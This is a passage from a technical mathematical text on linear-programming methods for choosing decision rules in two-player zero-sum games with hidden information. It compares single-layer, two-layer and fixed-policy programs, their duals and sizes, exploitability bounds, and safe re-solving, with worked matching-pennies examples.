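Each player has one history at the start, so there is one variable v. There are eight variables β, one for each combination of later policy, guess and observation. Once each β has risen to its bound, two constraints on v remain:

v ≤ ½ θ(L, ½) + ¾ θ(L, ¼) + 2 θ(R, ½) + (3/2) θ(R, ¼) if player 2 guesses L,
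v ≤ (3/2) θ(L, ½) + (7/4) θ(L, ¼) + θ(R, ½) + ½ θ(R, ¼) if player 2 guesses R

For example, the coefficient 2 is the sum of the 1 earned by picking R against a wrong guess and the 1 guaranteed by then playing T half the time.

The solution is θ(L, ¼) = θ(R, ½) = 1/2, with v = 11/8. Summing θ over the later policies shows that player 1 picks L and R equally often. The value of the whole game is also 11/8, because no later policy can secure more than 3/4 after L or 1 after R.

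Neither stored policy depends on the pick, although player 1 knows it. The program combines them into a better policy that plays T with probability 1/4 after L and 1/2 after R. If θ had to be a product, player 1 would have to use the same draw after both picks and could secure at most 5/4.

### The single-layer version

The main text of the 2025 paper has a different program, Theorem 6, with only one layer of auxiliary variables. It treats player 2's later replies as complete plans. Such a plan φ names a value vector α in Γ for each observation z2 that player 2 may receive next. Writing α(z2) for that vector, player 1's payoff under the plan is

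φ(s, h1, a1, a2) = r(s, a1, a2) + Σ p(s′, z1, z2 | s, a1, a2) α(z2)(s′, (h1, a1, z1)), summed over s′, z1 and z2

This formula counts the reward once, as it should. Let Φ(Γ) be the set of all plans for Γ. The program is

maximise Σ Pr(h2) v(h2, Γ), summed over h2 and Γ
subject to v(h2, Γ) ≤ Σ θ(a1, Γ | h1) c(s, h1 | h2) φ(s, h1, a1, a2) for every h2, Γ, a2 and every φ in Φ(Γ), summed over s, h1 and a1,
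Σ θ(a1, Γ | h1) = 1 for every h1, summed over a1 and Γ, and θ ≥ 0

The program now has an auxiliary variable for each pair of an opponent history and a vector set. The weights Pr(h2) appear in the objective again because the coefficients contain the conditional occupancy state c instead of o.

The number of plans quickly becomes a problem. If Γ has m vectors and player 2 has k possible observations, Φ(Γ) has mᵏ members, one for each way to assign vectors to observations. With 20 vectors and two observations, that is 400 plans. Escudie and colleagues tested their solver on pursuit–evasion games with six private observations, where 20 vectors would give 64 million.

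The two-layer program doesn't have to list these plans, because different observations lead to different histories and player 2 can choose the worst vector after each one separately. The variable β(Γ, h2, a2, z2) records that choice. For each Γ, h2 and a2, the program needs mk inequalities for β, or 120 with 20 vectors and six observations. Auxiliary variables gave the same saving in the one-stage game, and here it is applied one stage later.

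### Where the two versions disagree

Escudie and colleagues present the two-layer program as a way to reduce the number of constraints, but the two programs can give different answers when the solver has stored few later policies. The calculations below are not in their paper but are short enough to check by hand.

Take stage 0 of hidden-choice matching pennies again, with only "guess heads" and "guess tails" stored. Player 1's action at this stage has no effect, so all that matters is the total probability g of drawing "guess heads". In the single-layer program, the two auxiliary variables satisfy

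v(heads) ≤ g and v(heads) ≤ −g,
v(tails) ≤ −(1 − g) and v(tails) ≤ 1 − g

In each line, the first bound applies if player 2 hides heads and the second if it hides tails. The best values are v(heads) = −g and v(tails) = −(1 − g), which add up to −1 for any g.

In the two-layer program there is one variable v, and player 2's action bounds the sum over both later policies:

v ≤ g − (1 − g) = 2g − 1 if player 2 hides heads,
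v ≤ −g + (1 − g) = 1 − 2g if player 2 hides tails

The solution is g = 1/2 and v = 0, the true value of the game.

The single-layer program allows player 2 to hide tails when player 1 has drawn "guess heads" and heads when player 1 has drawn "guess tails", so player 2 in effect sees the draw before acting. The problem starts in the paper's Corollary 1, on which Theorem 6 depends. After the maximum and minimum are exchanged, a single minimum over a2 should apply to the whole average over later policies. The corollary instead takes a separate minimum for each policy and averages the results, which can give a lower value.

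Storing "guess each side half the time" makes both programs return the same value, 0. This strategy's payoff is 0 whichever side player 2 hides, so player 1 can put all the weight on it.

The gap can also change player 1's decision rule. Suppose player 1 can leave the game at stage 0 for a payoff of −1/2. With only the two pure guesses stored, the single-layer program computes the value of staying as −1, so its rule is to leave. The two-layer program gives the correct rule, which is to stay. In the pick-and-guess game above, by contrast, the single-layer program gives the right rule but a value of 5/4 instead of 11/8.

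A small change would repair the single-layer program without reducing the number of plans. It would add a2 as an index on the auxiliary variables and introduce a new variable for each h2. For every a2, this new variable must be at most the sum of the auxiliary variables over Γ.

The two-layer program also gives player 2 too much information about the draw, but only at later stages. The variables β take a separate minimum for each Γ, so player 2's later replies can depend on which policy player 1 drew. Suppose nothing happens at stage 0 and the players show their pennies simultaneously at stage 1. If only "show heads" and "show tails" are stored for player 1, each policy's vector set contains +1 and −1, one for each reply. The variables β then equal −g and −(1 − g), so the two-layer program also returns −1. Storing the half-half policy again raises the value to 0.

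### The dual programs

The dual shows how player 2 should reply, and it makes the difference between the versions easier to see. For the two-layer program, give each bound on v(h2) a multiplier d2(a2 | h2), each bound on β a multiplier y(Γ, α, h2, a2, z2), and each sum over θ a multiplier w(h1). Since v and β can be positive or negative, their multipliers must balance exactly. The dual is

minimise Σ w(h1), summed over h1
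subject to w(h1) ≥ Σ y(Γ, α, h2, a2, z2) Gα(h1, h2, a1, a2, z2) for every h1, a1 and Γ, summed over h2, a2, z2 and the vectors α in Γ,
Σ y(Γ, α, h2, a2, z2) = d2(a2 | h2) for every Γ, h2, a2 and z2, summed over α,
Σ d2(a2 | h2) = 1 for every h2, summed over a2, with d2 ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

So d2 is a decision rule for player 2. Dividing y by d2(a2 | h2) gives the probability that player 2 uses the reply behind α after h2, a2 and z2, if player 1 has drawn Γ. The variable w(h1) is the probability of h1 times the most player 1 can get there by choosing an action and a stored later policy. The dual therefore finds the rule that minimizes what player 1 can get, and this minimum is the program's value. The rule cannot depend on Γ, although player 2's later replies can.

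In the pick-and-guess game, player 2 should guess R with probability 5/8 and L with probability 3/8. Player 1 then gets at most 5/8 + 3/4 = 11/8 by picking L, and at most 3/8 + 1 = 11/8 by picking R.

The later replies in the dual are less reliable because they only have to work against stored policies. For example, in one solution of the dual, player 2 always replies r after L. This limits both stored policies to at most 3/4, but a player 1 who picked L and then always played B would get 1 in the second stage. Mixing l and r with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 would prevent this, but nothing in the dual favors that mixture.

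For the single-layer program, give the bound on v(h2, Γ) a multiplier λ(Γ, φ, h2, a2). The dual is

minimise Σ w(h1), summed over h1
subject to w(h1) ≥ Σ λ(Γ, φ, h2, a2) c(s, h1 | h2) φ(s, h1, a1, a2) for every h1, a1 and Γ, summed over s, h2, a2 and the plans φ in Φ(Γ),
Σ λ(Γ, φ, h2, a2) = Pr(h2) for every h2 and every Γ, summed over φ and a2, and λ ≥ 0

Here player 2 has a full set of action probabilities for each Γ, and these may not all fit a single decision rule d2. In hidden-choice matching pennies, player 2 hides tails against "guess heads" and heads against "guess tails", which gives w = −1. In the dual of the two-layer program, player 2 must use the same probabilities against both guesses, so it hides each side half the time and w = 0.

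The 2025 paper prints a dual for the single-layer program as Corollary D.4, but its indices are inconsistent. The variables on the left of its constraints depend on player 2's history, while the constraints run over player 1's histories. The objective contains Γ without summing over it. The weights λ sum to 1 across all vector sets together instead of within each set. Even with the other indices corrected, this condition on λ would give −1/2 in matching pennies, which is neither program's value. The sizes stated in the corollary are consistent with the dual derived here.

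### A program built from stored replies of player 2

The solver of Delage and colleagues also chooses decision rules by linear programming, but it stores strategies of player 2 instead of player 1. Each stored item i contains a decision rule for player 2 at the current stage, a later strategy, and upper bounds on what player 1 can get against that strategy at each of its next histories. For each item, the solver computes a number M(h1, a1, i) from the reward, these bounds and the Lipschitz allowance for a change of conditionals. Player 1's program is

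maximise v
subject to v ≤ Σ d1(a1 | h1) M(h1, a1, i) for every stored item i, summed over h1 and a1,
with d1 a decision rule of player 1

This is the matrix-game program with stored strategies as columns. It is optimistic for player 1 because player 2 can use only the stored strategies, so its value is never below V(o). The programs of Escudie and colleagues are pessimistic because they limit player 1's later policies instead.

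In the dual, player 2 draws a stored item with probability ψ(i), plays its rule now and follows its strategy afterwards:

minimise Σ w(h1), summed over h1
subject to w(h1) ≥ Σ ψ(i) M(h1, a1, i) for every h1 and a1, summed over i,
Σ ψ(i) = 1 and ψ ≥ 0

(The printed dual has a single variable in place of the variables w(h1), which is correct only if player 1 has one possible history.) Delage and colleagues show that this draw gives player 2 a real strategy against which player 1 cannot get more than the program's value.

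The opposite error occurs in matching pennies. If the solver has stored only the strategies "hide heads" and "hide tails", the bound for each is 1, because player 1 can guess correctly against either. The program therefore returns 1, as if player 1 could see which of the two strategies player 2 had drawn. Storing "hide each side half the time" adds the constraint v ≤ 0, and the program then returns the true value, 0.

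Escudie and colleagues describe a full form of this method, with one constraint for each deterministic decision rule of player 2:

v ≤ ρ(o, d1, d2) + V′(o′)

The number of constraints then grows exponentially with the number of player 2's histories. In practice, Delage and colleagues use only the decision rules already encountered in their search, and these rules may randomise.

Randomising matters for more than speed. Even with the exact continuation value, a full list of deterministic rules can be inadequate, because V′ may be lower after a random choice than after any deterministic one. In matching pennies, V′ is 1 after either pure choice and 0 after an even mixture, so the full list gives v = 1, while a single stored rule that mixes evenly gives v = 0.

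### A program with one fixed later policy

In 2026, Escudie and colleagues simplified the two-layer program by fixing player 1's later policy in advance. Their solver keeps one current policy for each player and improves it repeatedly. When it looks for a better rule at some stage, it assumes that player 1 will follow its current policy from the next stage onwards. There is then only one vector set, Λ, and the program becomes

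maximise Σ v(h2), summed over h2
subject to v(h2) ≤ Σ β(h2, a2, z2) for every h2 and a2, summed over z2,
β(h2, a2, z2) ≤ Σ d1(a1 | h1) Gα(h1, h2, a1, a2, z2) for every α in Λ and every h2, a2 and z2, summed over h1 and a1,
with d1 a decision rule of player 1

This version needs neither the minimax exchange nor the joint variable. Player 1 randomizes only its action, so there is no other random draw for player 2 to see. If Λ is complete, the program gives the exact worst-case value of using d1 now and the fixed policy later.

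Because the later policy is fixed, player 1 cannot combine several later policies. In the pick-and-guess game, the program returns 5/4 if the fixed policy plays T with probability 1/2, and 9/8 if it plays T with probability 1/4. The two-layer program combines the two policies and reaches 11/8. At stage 0 of hidden-choice matching pennies, the fixed policy "guess heads" gives −1, and no choice of d1 can improve on that. To do better, the solver must first change the later policy in a separate step at the later stage.

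### Sizes

The 2026 paper compares the size of its own program with the sizes of the two-layer program and the full form of Delage and colleagues' method. The table below adds the single-layer program. H1 and H2 are the numbers of histories that players 1 and 2 may hold, A1 and A2 are their numbers of actions, and Z2 is the number of player 2's observations. K is the number of stored vector sets, and m is the number of vectors in each.

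| Program | Variables | Main inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer (Theorem 6) | K(H1·A1 + H2) | K·m^Z2·H2·A2 |
| Two-layer (Theorem D.3) | K(H1·A1 + H2·A2·Z2) + H2 | K·m·H2·A2·Z2 |
| All deterministic replies | H1·A1 + 1 | A2^H2 |
| One fixed later policy | H1·A1 + H2·A2·Z2 + H2 | m·H2·A2·Z2 |

The two programs with variables β also have H2·A2 bounds on v(h2), and every program has one equation for each of player 1's histories.

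The entry for the two-layer program differs from the one Escudie and colleagues print, because their count of variables multiplies H1·A1 by K but not H2·A2·Z2. Theorem D.3 has separate variables β for each vector set, so both terms should be multiplied by K. The corrected count agrees better with their remark that fixing the later policy divides the numbers of variables and constraints by K, since only the number of variables v(h2), which is H2, stays the same.

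Suppose each player has two actions and two observations, and two stages have passed, so that each may hold 16 histories. With 10 stored vector sets of 20 vectors each, the numbers are:

| Program | Variables | Main inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | 480 | 128,000 |
| Two-layer | 976 | 12,800 |
| All deterministic replies | 33 | 65,536 |
| One fixed later policy | 112 | 1,280 |

One stage later, each player may hold 64 histories. The two-layer program then has 51,200 main inequalities if the stored sets stay the same size, while the number of deterministic replies rises to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion.

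A solver that uses the two-layer program usually adds a vector set for each occupancy state it samples, and Escudie and colleagues point out that longer games need more samples to cover the larger space of occupancy states. K therefore grows with the number of histories. They report that removing K from the program matters little in short games but is critical in long ones.

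## When the program returns an optimal rule

A decision rule d1 is optimal at an occupancy state o if player 1 can follow it with some later policy and secure V(o), the value of the game from o onwards. This definition takes o as given, so it assumes that both players really used the decision rules that produced it. Whether the greedy linear program finds an optimal rule depends on the game and on the vector sets the solver has stored. (The program here is the two-layer version with the corrected reward.)

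### Conditions on the game and on the stored policies

The sets of states, actions and observations must be finite, as must the number of stages. Otherwise there may be no optimal rule. For example, if each player names a whole number and the larger one wins, then whatever rule player 1 uses, player 2 can name a number that almost certainly wins, and player 1 can do the same to player 2. The two sides of the minimax equation are then −1 and 1.

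The game must have only two players, and their payoffs must sum to zero. Player 2's best reply is then also the most harmful one for player 1, which is the reply the auxiliary variables describe. Both players must have perfect recall, so that player 1 can remember which later policy it drew and player 2 can choose its reply at each history separately.

The remaining conditions concern the stored vector sets. Suppose d1 followed by a later policy π1 secures V(o), and the solver has stored the complete vector set Γ of π1. The program can then put all its probability on Γ, with θ(a1, Γ | h1) = d1(a1 | h1), and achieve the value V(o). If the other stored sets are valid, no solution has a higher value, so one suitable later policy is enough. But π1 must be optimal as part of a plan that starts at o. In hidden-choice matching pennies, "guess heads" is an optimal later policy once player 2 has hidden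 each side half the time, but storing only its vector set gives a value of −1 at stage 0.

The program also returns an optimal rule if the stored sets give the exact continuation value at every occupancy state that can follow o. This condition is harder to meet because it can require infinitely many sets. One example is the version of the L/R game in which neither player sees whether L or R holds. If the probability q of L is below 2/5, player 1 should play T with probability (2 − 3q)/(4 − 8q), and the value is (4 − 8q + q²)/(4 − 8q). This value is a curve in q, while the worst-case value of any single rule consists of straight lines, so a finite collection can match the curve only at isolated points.

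At the last stage the continuation value is zero, so a single vector set containing only the zero vector represents it exactly, and the program reduces to the one-stage program. Backward induction therefore starts from an exact solution, and errors enter only at earlier stages.

The misprinted reward formula in the 2025 paper matters more at those earlier stages. At the last stage it scales every payoff equally, which changes the value but not the best rule. Earlier, it gives immediate rewards too much weight. With two observations, an action that earns 1 now and nothing later would count as 2, so the program would select it over an action that earns nothing now and 3/2 later.

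### A chain of inequalities

Solvers usually have an incomplete collection. Let W′(o′) be the continuation value according to the stored sets, which is the largest of their worst-case values at o′. If every stored set is a valid lower bound on what its policy secures, then

max over d1 of min over d2 of [ρ(o, d1, d2) + W′(o′)]
≤ value of the program
≤ worst-case value of the strategy built from its solution
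≤ V(o)

The first inequality follows from the derivation of the program, which rewrote the top line as a maximum over d1 and a probability distribution ξ over later policies. If d1 and ξ attain this maximum, then θ(a1, Γ | h1) = ξ(Γ) d1(a1 | h1) satisfies the program's constraints and gives the same value, so the program's optimum is at least as high as the top line.

For the second, suppose player 1 draws an action and a later policy with the probabilities θ(a1, Γ | h1), while player 2 takes a2 at h2, observes z2 and then follows some plan. Player 2 cannot see the draw, so its plan is the same for every Γ. For each Γ, player 1's payoff against this plan is at least β(Γ, h2, a2, z2), because β is no greater than player 1's payoff against any reply. Adding these payoffs over Γ and z2 gives at least v(h2) for every a2. Adding over h2 then gives at least the value of the program.

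The third inequality holds because the strategy is equivalent to an ordinary policy, and V(o) is the highest worst-case value of any policy from o onwards.

The first inequality can be strict. Suppose player 1 privately sees A or B, each with probability 1/2, and bets on one of them at the next stage. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. Player 2 has nothing to do. The solver has stored the policies "bet on A" and "bet on B", each of which pays 1/2 on average, so W′ is 1/2. In the program, however, player 1 can choose "bet on A" after seeing A and "bet on B" after seeing B. The constraint on v becomes

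v ≤ ½ θ(bet on A | A) + ½ θ(bet on B | B)

and the solution has v = 1. Player 1 can really obtain this payoff, because it knows what it saw.

The decision rule can also differ. Suppose player 1 may leave the game before betting, for a payoff of 3/4. A rule that is greedy for W′ must be paired with a single later policy, so the best such rule is to stay after A and leave after B (or the reverse), which gives ½ · 1 + ½ · ¾ = 7/8. The program's rule is to stay in both cases, for a payoff of 1. Escudie and colleagues describe the program as finding the greedy rule for the stored value function, but when the collection is incomplete, the program may find a better rule.

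This advantage disappears if the players learn A or B only after the current stage, from a public observation. Player 1 must then draw the later policy before the observation arrives, and the program returns 1/2. The general value formula in the 2025 paper (Theorem 5) takes a separate maximum over the stored sets for each public history, which here gives 1. The chain holds for the single maximum used in the proof of Theorem D.3, but its first step would fail if W′ were computed with separate maxima. Storing the policy "bet on whatever the observation showed" removes the discrepancy between the program and the formula.

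A gap at the second inequality arises because the variables β let player 2's later replies depend on the draw. This is why the program returned −1 instead of 0 in the simultaneous version of matching pennies.

The second inequality also requires the stored sets to be valid. A set is always valid if it contains every later plan of player 2. To save space, Escudie and colleagues keep only the vectors that are worst for player 1 at sampled conditional occupancy states, but such a set may overestimate the policy's value elsewhere. In their 2024 paper, they call an update sound if it improves the value at some occupancy state and doesn't overestimate it at any, but their proof of soundness compares values only at sampled occupancy states. If the sets are incomplete, a solver should compute player 2's best response to the finished policy before reporting what that policy secures.

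For the program with one fixed later policy in Escudie and colleagues' 2026 paper, the first three quantities in the chain are equal if the vector set is complete. A loss can then occur only in the last step, when the fixed policy is not part of an optimal plan. The paper's convergence guarantee therefore applies to repeatedly improving both policies, and it assumes exact local solutions and sufficient coverage of the occupancy states.

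### A bound on exploitability

The chain gives no indication of how far the program's value may be below V(o). In 2025, Escudie and colleagues proposed a bound for the whole policy their solver computes, based on how densely it samples. For each conditional occupancy state that play could produce, find the distance to the nearest sampled one at the same stage, again as a sum of absolute differences. The sample density δ is the largest of these distances, so a smaller δ means better coverage. Let m be a number that no reward exceeds in absolute value, and let the stages run from 0 to ℓ. Their Theorem 7 states that

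exploitability ≤ 4mδ/(1 − γ)² · [1 + (ℓ + 1)γ^(ℓ+2) − (ℓ + 2)γ^(ℓ+1)]

With γ = 0.9 and four stages (ℓ = 3), the bound is about 32.6mδ. All eight of the paper's benchmark games have a discount factor of γ = 1, where the formula gives zero divided by zero. Its limit as γ approaches 1 is 2(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2)mδ, or 40mδ for four stages.

The proof splits exploitability into the amount by which the solver's estimate falls short of the game's value and the amount by which the estimate exceeds what the computed policy guarantees. Each of these gaps is a sum over stages. At every stage, the proof replaces the occupancy state that play has reached with a nearby one made of sampled conditionals, where the stored value already accounts for the best rule. This replacement adds at most 2mδ times the number of stages left to the gap. With four stages and no discounting, each gap is at most 2mδ(4 + 3 + 2 +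 1) = 20mδ.

If every vector set is complete, the chain of inequalities rules out the second gap, and the bound falls to 20mδ.

Even then, the sample must be dense for the bound to be useful. Total reward over four stages lies between −4m and 4m, so exploitability cannot exceed 8m, and 40mδ improves on this only if δ is below 1/5. In general, δ must be below 1/(ℓ + 2). The rewards in the pursuit–evasion benchmarks run from −100 to 0. Adding 50 to every reward reduces m from 100 to 50 without changing any policy's exploitability. But for the bound to guarantee an exploitability below 1 over four stages, δ would still have to be below 1/2000.

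The theorem also has a gap. The density δ covers the conditional occupancy states but not the probabilities of player 2's histories, while the proof assumes that the solver has sampled a nearby occupancy state with the right probabilities too. Suppose that in hidden-choice matching pennies player 1 may also pass at stage 1, for a payoff of 1/2. The solver samples two occupancy states at that stage, one where player 2 certainly hid heads and one where player 2 certainly hid tails. It stores "guess heads" and "guess tails", but never "pass". If we ignore player 1's first action, which has no effect, the sample contains every possible conditional occupancy state, so δ is 0 and the theorem implies that exploitability is 0. But no mixture of the two guesses guarantees more than 0, while passing guarantees 1/2.

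The 2024 version measures density over whole occupancy states, which avoids this problem. An even chance of heads and tails is then at distance 1 from both samples. But the 2024 theorem bounds only the error in the estimated value, not the exploitability of the policy.

Pruning weakens the guarantee further. One kind deletes every vector set that is not the best at any sampled occupancy state. Another deletes a sampled occupancy state if the set chosen for a different state gives almost the same value there. According to Escudie and colleagues, the solver can control the error from either kind alone, but when it uses both, the errors may compound and the formal guarantee is lost.

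Deleting vector sets can reduce the program's value even when W′ stays the same at every sample. In the A/B game, suppose the solver has sampled only one occupancy state at the betting stage, and A and B are equally likely in it. "Bet on A" and "bet on B" tie there, but the pruning algorithm counts only one of them as best. Deleting the other leaves W′ at 1/2 but lowers the program's value from 1 to 1/2.

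### Other kinds of game

If payoffs do not sum to zero, the program still finds a rule with a guaranteed payoff, but that rule may be a poor choice. Suppose player 1 chooses between T and B. With T, player 1 gets 3 if player 2 replies l and 0 if player 2 replies r. With B, player 1 always gets 1. Player 2 gets 1 for l and 0 for r. The program returns B because it guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1, while T could yield 0. But player 2 has no reason to reply r, so player 1 should play T and get 3.

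With several stages, the continuation value becomes ambiguous. Suppose the players next face a game that pays each of them 2 for the pair (T, l), 1 for (B, r) and 0 otherwise. The game has three equilibria, in which player 1 gets 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively. If player 1 can instead take 3/2 and leave before the game starts, the right choice depends on which equilibrium the players will reach, and no single function V′ contains that information.

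A third player causes the same difficulties even if all payoffs sum to zero. Any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a player who has no actions and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total.

A separate problem arises when two opponents both try to hurt player 1 but cannot coordinate. Suppose players 2 and 3 each secretly pick heads or tails, and player 1 then picks a side. Player 1 gets 0 if both opponents have picked the opposite side, and 1 otherwise. Player 1 can guarantee at most 1/2, because whatever rule it uses, both opponents may happen to pick the side that hurts it more. But if the opponents first commit to independent probabilities, their best choice is to pick each side half the time, and player 1 can then get 3/4. Backward induction on occupancy states would return 3/4, which is more than player 1 can guarantee. The minimax theorem fails here because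 the chance that both opponents pick heads is the product of their separate probabilities. If a single opponent controlled both picks, it could toss one coin for both, and both values would be 1/2.

Members of a team may share a goal but have different information. Suppose two partners each see one of two independent fair coins, and the team receives 1 if each partner correctly names the other's coin. One player who saw both coins would always win. The partners can win with probability at most 1/2, because neither can guess an unseen coin with a higher chance of being right. They achieve 1/2 if each names the coin they see, since both are then right whenever the coins match. If the team is player 1 and the program treats it as one player who sees both coins, the program returns 1 instead of 1/2. If the team is the opponent and player 1 loses 1 whenever the team succeeds, the program returns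 −1 instead of −1/2. Treating the team as one player with imperfect recall gives the right game, but that game is computationally hard to solve, and the linear program no longer applies.

### Nonlinear estimates of the continuation value

The program needs a piecewise-linear continuation value, even in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose player 2 sees L or R with equal probability, and a solver estimates the continuation value as (2u − 1)², where u is the overall probability that player 2 replies l. Player 1 gets 1 if player 2 replies l in both cases or r in both cases, and 0 if player 2 replies l in one case and r in the other. The best reply under L therefore depends on the reply under R, so the worst case is not a sum of separate minima, and one auxiliary variable for each history cannot represent it.

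Delage and colleagues considered using their Lipschitz bounds on the value directly. These bounds are also nonlinear, and Delage and colleagues judged the resulting max–min problem intractable, so they moved to the program built from player 2's stored replies.

Vector sets avoid the difficulty, but they give only lower bounds, as Escudie and colleagues noted in 2024. They therefore cannot support search methods that use optimistic estimates to decide where to explore.

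### Several optimal solutions

The program often has more than one solution. If its value equals V(o), the chain of inequalities implies that every solution gives an optimal strategy at o. The resulting rules may differ considerably, and they may prescribe anything at player 1's histories that have probability zero in o, because all their coefficients are zero.

If the value is below V(o), solutions with the same program value can secure different amounts. In the simultaneous version of matching pennies, with only "show heads" and "show tails" stored, every mixture of the two has a program value of −1. Always showing heads secures only −1, but showing each side half the time secures 0. The result may therefore depend on the algorithm. The simplex method stops at a corner of the set of solutions, which here means always showing heads or always showing tails. An interior-point method approaches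 the solutions from inside the feasible set and tends towards the even mixture.

An exact program can have the same ambiguity. Delage and colleagues point out that if player 2 has hidden each side of the coin half the time, every guessing rule is optimal at stage 1, including "always guess heads", which player 2 could beat every time by hiding tails.

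## From a rule optimal at one point to a strategy safe in the whole game

Player 1 cannot see which decision rules player 2 has used, so a rule that is optimal at one occupancy state may earn less than the game's value in actual play. For example, in hidden-choice matching pennies, let q be the probability that player 2 hides heads and g the probability that player 1 guesses heads. Player 1's expected payoff is (2q − 1)(2g − 1). At q = 1/2 this is 0 for every g, so all guesses tie and the greedy linear program may return g = 1, which means always guessing heads. If player 2 then hides tails, player 1 gets −1, although the value of the game is 0.

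Delage and colleagues call a rule locally consistent if it belongs to an equilibrium of the game that starts at the given occupancy state, and globally consistent if it belongs to an equilibrium of the whole game. At q = 1/2, "always guess heads" is only locally consistent. Other researchers call this difficulty a safety problem.

A simple rule for choosing among tied solutions will not fix this. An even mixture happens to be right here, but not in the earlier variant with the double payoff for tails. In that variant, every guess has the same expected payoff when player 2 hides heads with its equilibrium probability of 2/3, but an even mixture guarantees only 1/2, while guessing heads with probability 2/3 guarantees 2/3. The right mixture depends on what player 2 would gain by changing q, and a program that takes q as given cannot account for that.

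### Storing the strategy behind each value

Whenever the solver of Delage and colleagues stores a bound on the value, it also stores a strategy that secures the bound. It never builds a strategy by joining the rules it finds at separate occupancy states. For player 1, each stored item contains a decision rule, a lower bound on player 1's payoff at each history player 2 may hold next, and a probability distribution over items for the next stage. To play, player 1 draws an item, uses its rule, and then draws the next stage's item from its distribution.

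These distributions come from the dual of player 2's program, in which player 1 can use only stored strategies. As before, the dual gives a mixture that guarantees the program's value. Player 1's own program, which is optimistic, guides the search.

In matching pennies, suppose the solver first visits q = 1/2 and stores "always guess heads", which pays 1 if player 2 hid heads and −1 if it hid tails. At stage 0, player 2's program is then

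minimise u subject to u ≥ 2q − 1

and its solution is q = 0, with u = −1. The lower bound on the game's value is therefore −1, well below any valid upper bound, so the solver keeps searching. At q = 0 it finds and stores "always guess tails". Player 2's program gains the constraint u ≥ 1 − 2q, and its solution becomes q = 1/2 with u = 0. The dual puts probability 1/2 on each stored guess. Either guess alone can lose every time, but the mixture guarantees 0.

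Delage and colleagues prove that if the upper and lower bounds at the start of the game differ by at most ε, the two stored strategies form an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. They also prove that the solver brings the bounds this close in finite time. The finite-time proof covers the space of occupancy states with balls of radius ρ and uses the Lipschitz bound to limit how much the value changes inside each ball.

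The method is computationally demanding because of the number of balls. With four stages, no discounting and rewards that span a range of 1, ρ must be below ε/9. If each player has two actions and two observations, an occupancy state at the fourth stage covers 4,096 pairs of histories, and the number of balls can grow exponentially with the number of pairs. The stored strategies are easier to handle, since Player 1 can follow them as they are or convert them to an ordinary policy.

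The two-layer program of Escudie and colleagues also allows this kind of bookkeeping, because player 1 can remember which later policy it drew. In matching pennies, player 1 stays safe if it follows that policy, but not if it discards the draw and solves a new program at stage 1.

### Planning over everything player 2 may have done

Player 1 doesn't know the occupancy state, but it does know its own past decision rules. In their 2025 paper, Escudie and colleagues therefore let it plan over an occupancy set, the set of all occupancy states compatible with those rules. If the current set is X and player 1 uses d1, the next set is

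X′ = {o′(o, d1, d2) : o in X, d2 any decision rule of player 2}

Player 2's choices do not affect which set comes next. They only determine which member of the set is the true occupancy state.

Player 1 receives no reward in this planning problem until the end. It then receives the smallest expected total reward of any occupancy state in the final set, which is the worst-case value of its whole policy. A policy that maximises this number is safe by definition. Escudie and colleagues prove that backward induction works on these sets, and that the value of a set is

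W(X) = min over o in X of [G(o) + V(o)]

where G(o) is the expected reward collected so far and V(o) is the value of the rest of the game.

After stage 0 of matching pennies, X contains every q between 0 and 1. Nobody has received a reward yet and V is |2q − 1|, so W(X) = 0, with the minimum at q = 1/2. This gives the correct value but does not tell player 1 what to do. To choose its guess, player 1 has to solve

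maximise v subject to v ≤ 2g − 1 and v ≤ 1 − 2g

which gives g = 1/2. In the greedy program, by contrast, the objective averages the same two payoffs with fixed weights q and 1 − q. Here player 2 can still change the weights. In a longer game, the program for a late stage would have to include all of player 2's earlier decisions, much as the sequence form does. Escudie and colleagues accordingly describe planning over occupancy sets as difficult and compute something else in practice.

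They compute a path of occupancy states, one per stage. At each stage, the greedy program gives a rule for player 1, its dual gives a worst-case reply for player 2, and the two rules together lead to the next occupancy state. Player 1's rules along this path, in order, form player 1's policy.

This procedure does not remove the tie in matching pennies. When both pure guesses are stored, player 2 hides each side half the time in the dual solution of the two-layer program, so the procedure reaches q = 1/2. Every guess is optimal there, and the paper gives no rule for choosing among them. A solver can therefore follow the procedure correctly and return "always guess heads", which has an exploitability of 1.

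The paper's bound on exploitability does not rule out this outcome. As in the earlier example with the missing "pass" action, a solver that samples both sides of the coin has δ = 0, so the bound on its exploitability is 0. The cause here is different, because this failure can occur even when the solver has stored an optimal later policy and has the exact value at every q.

The proof fails when player 2 leaves the worst-case path. It replaces the resulting occupancy state with a nearby sampled one and assumes that player 1 uses the greedy rule for that sample. If player 2 switches to hiding tails, the nearby sample is q = 0, where the greedy rule is to guess tails. But player 1 has not seen the switch and still guesses heads.

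The theorems about occupancy sets are unaffected, since they concern policies that are optimal over the whole set. However, there is no proof that the policy the solver extracts is safe. Escudie and colleagues measured its exploitability separately, and those measurements do not depend on the bound.

### Safe re-solving

Poker programs often begin with a rough strategy for the whole game and then compute a finer one for the part that play has reached. To do this safely, player 1 must not make any of player 2's histories more attractive than it was under the rough strategy. Otherwise, player 2 could change its earlier play to reach that history.

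Let b(h2) be the worst-case payoff of player 1's original strategy when player 2 holds h2 at the start of the subgame, the part of the game to be solved again. Let Q(h2, a2) again be player 1's expected payoff in a one-stage subgame when player 2 replies a2. To compute Q, player 1 needs only the rules of the game and its own earlier decision rules, because player 2's past rules cancel out of the conditional occupancy state. The new rule must satisfy

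b(h2) ≤ v(h2) ≤ Q(h2, a2) for every h2 and every a2

If player 1 keeps its original strategy everywhere outside the subgame, player 2 cannot gain from the change, so exploitability cannot rise. In matching pennies, the original strategy of guessing each side half the time has b = 0 at both histories. The constraints become 2g − 1 ≥ 0 and 1 − 2g ≥ 0, which force g = 1/2. For a subgame with several stages, the sequence-form constraints replace the bounds involving Q.

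Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, impose these constraints by changing the game. At each history, player 2 may either enter the subgame or end play at once, in which case player 1 receives b(h2). In the linear program, this option is just one more reply:

maximise Σ w(h2) v(h2), summed over h2
subject to v(h2) ≤ b(h2) and v(h2) ≤ Q(h2, a2) for every h2 and every a2

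with d1 a decision rule and any positive weights w(h2). The original strategy already reaches v(h2) = b(h2) everywhere, which is the most the new constraint allows. Every solution must therefore do the same, and so gives player 2 no better reply than before.

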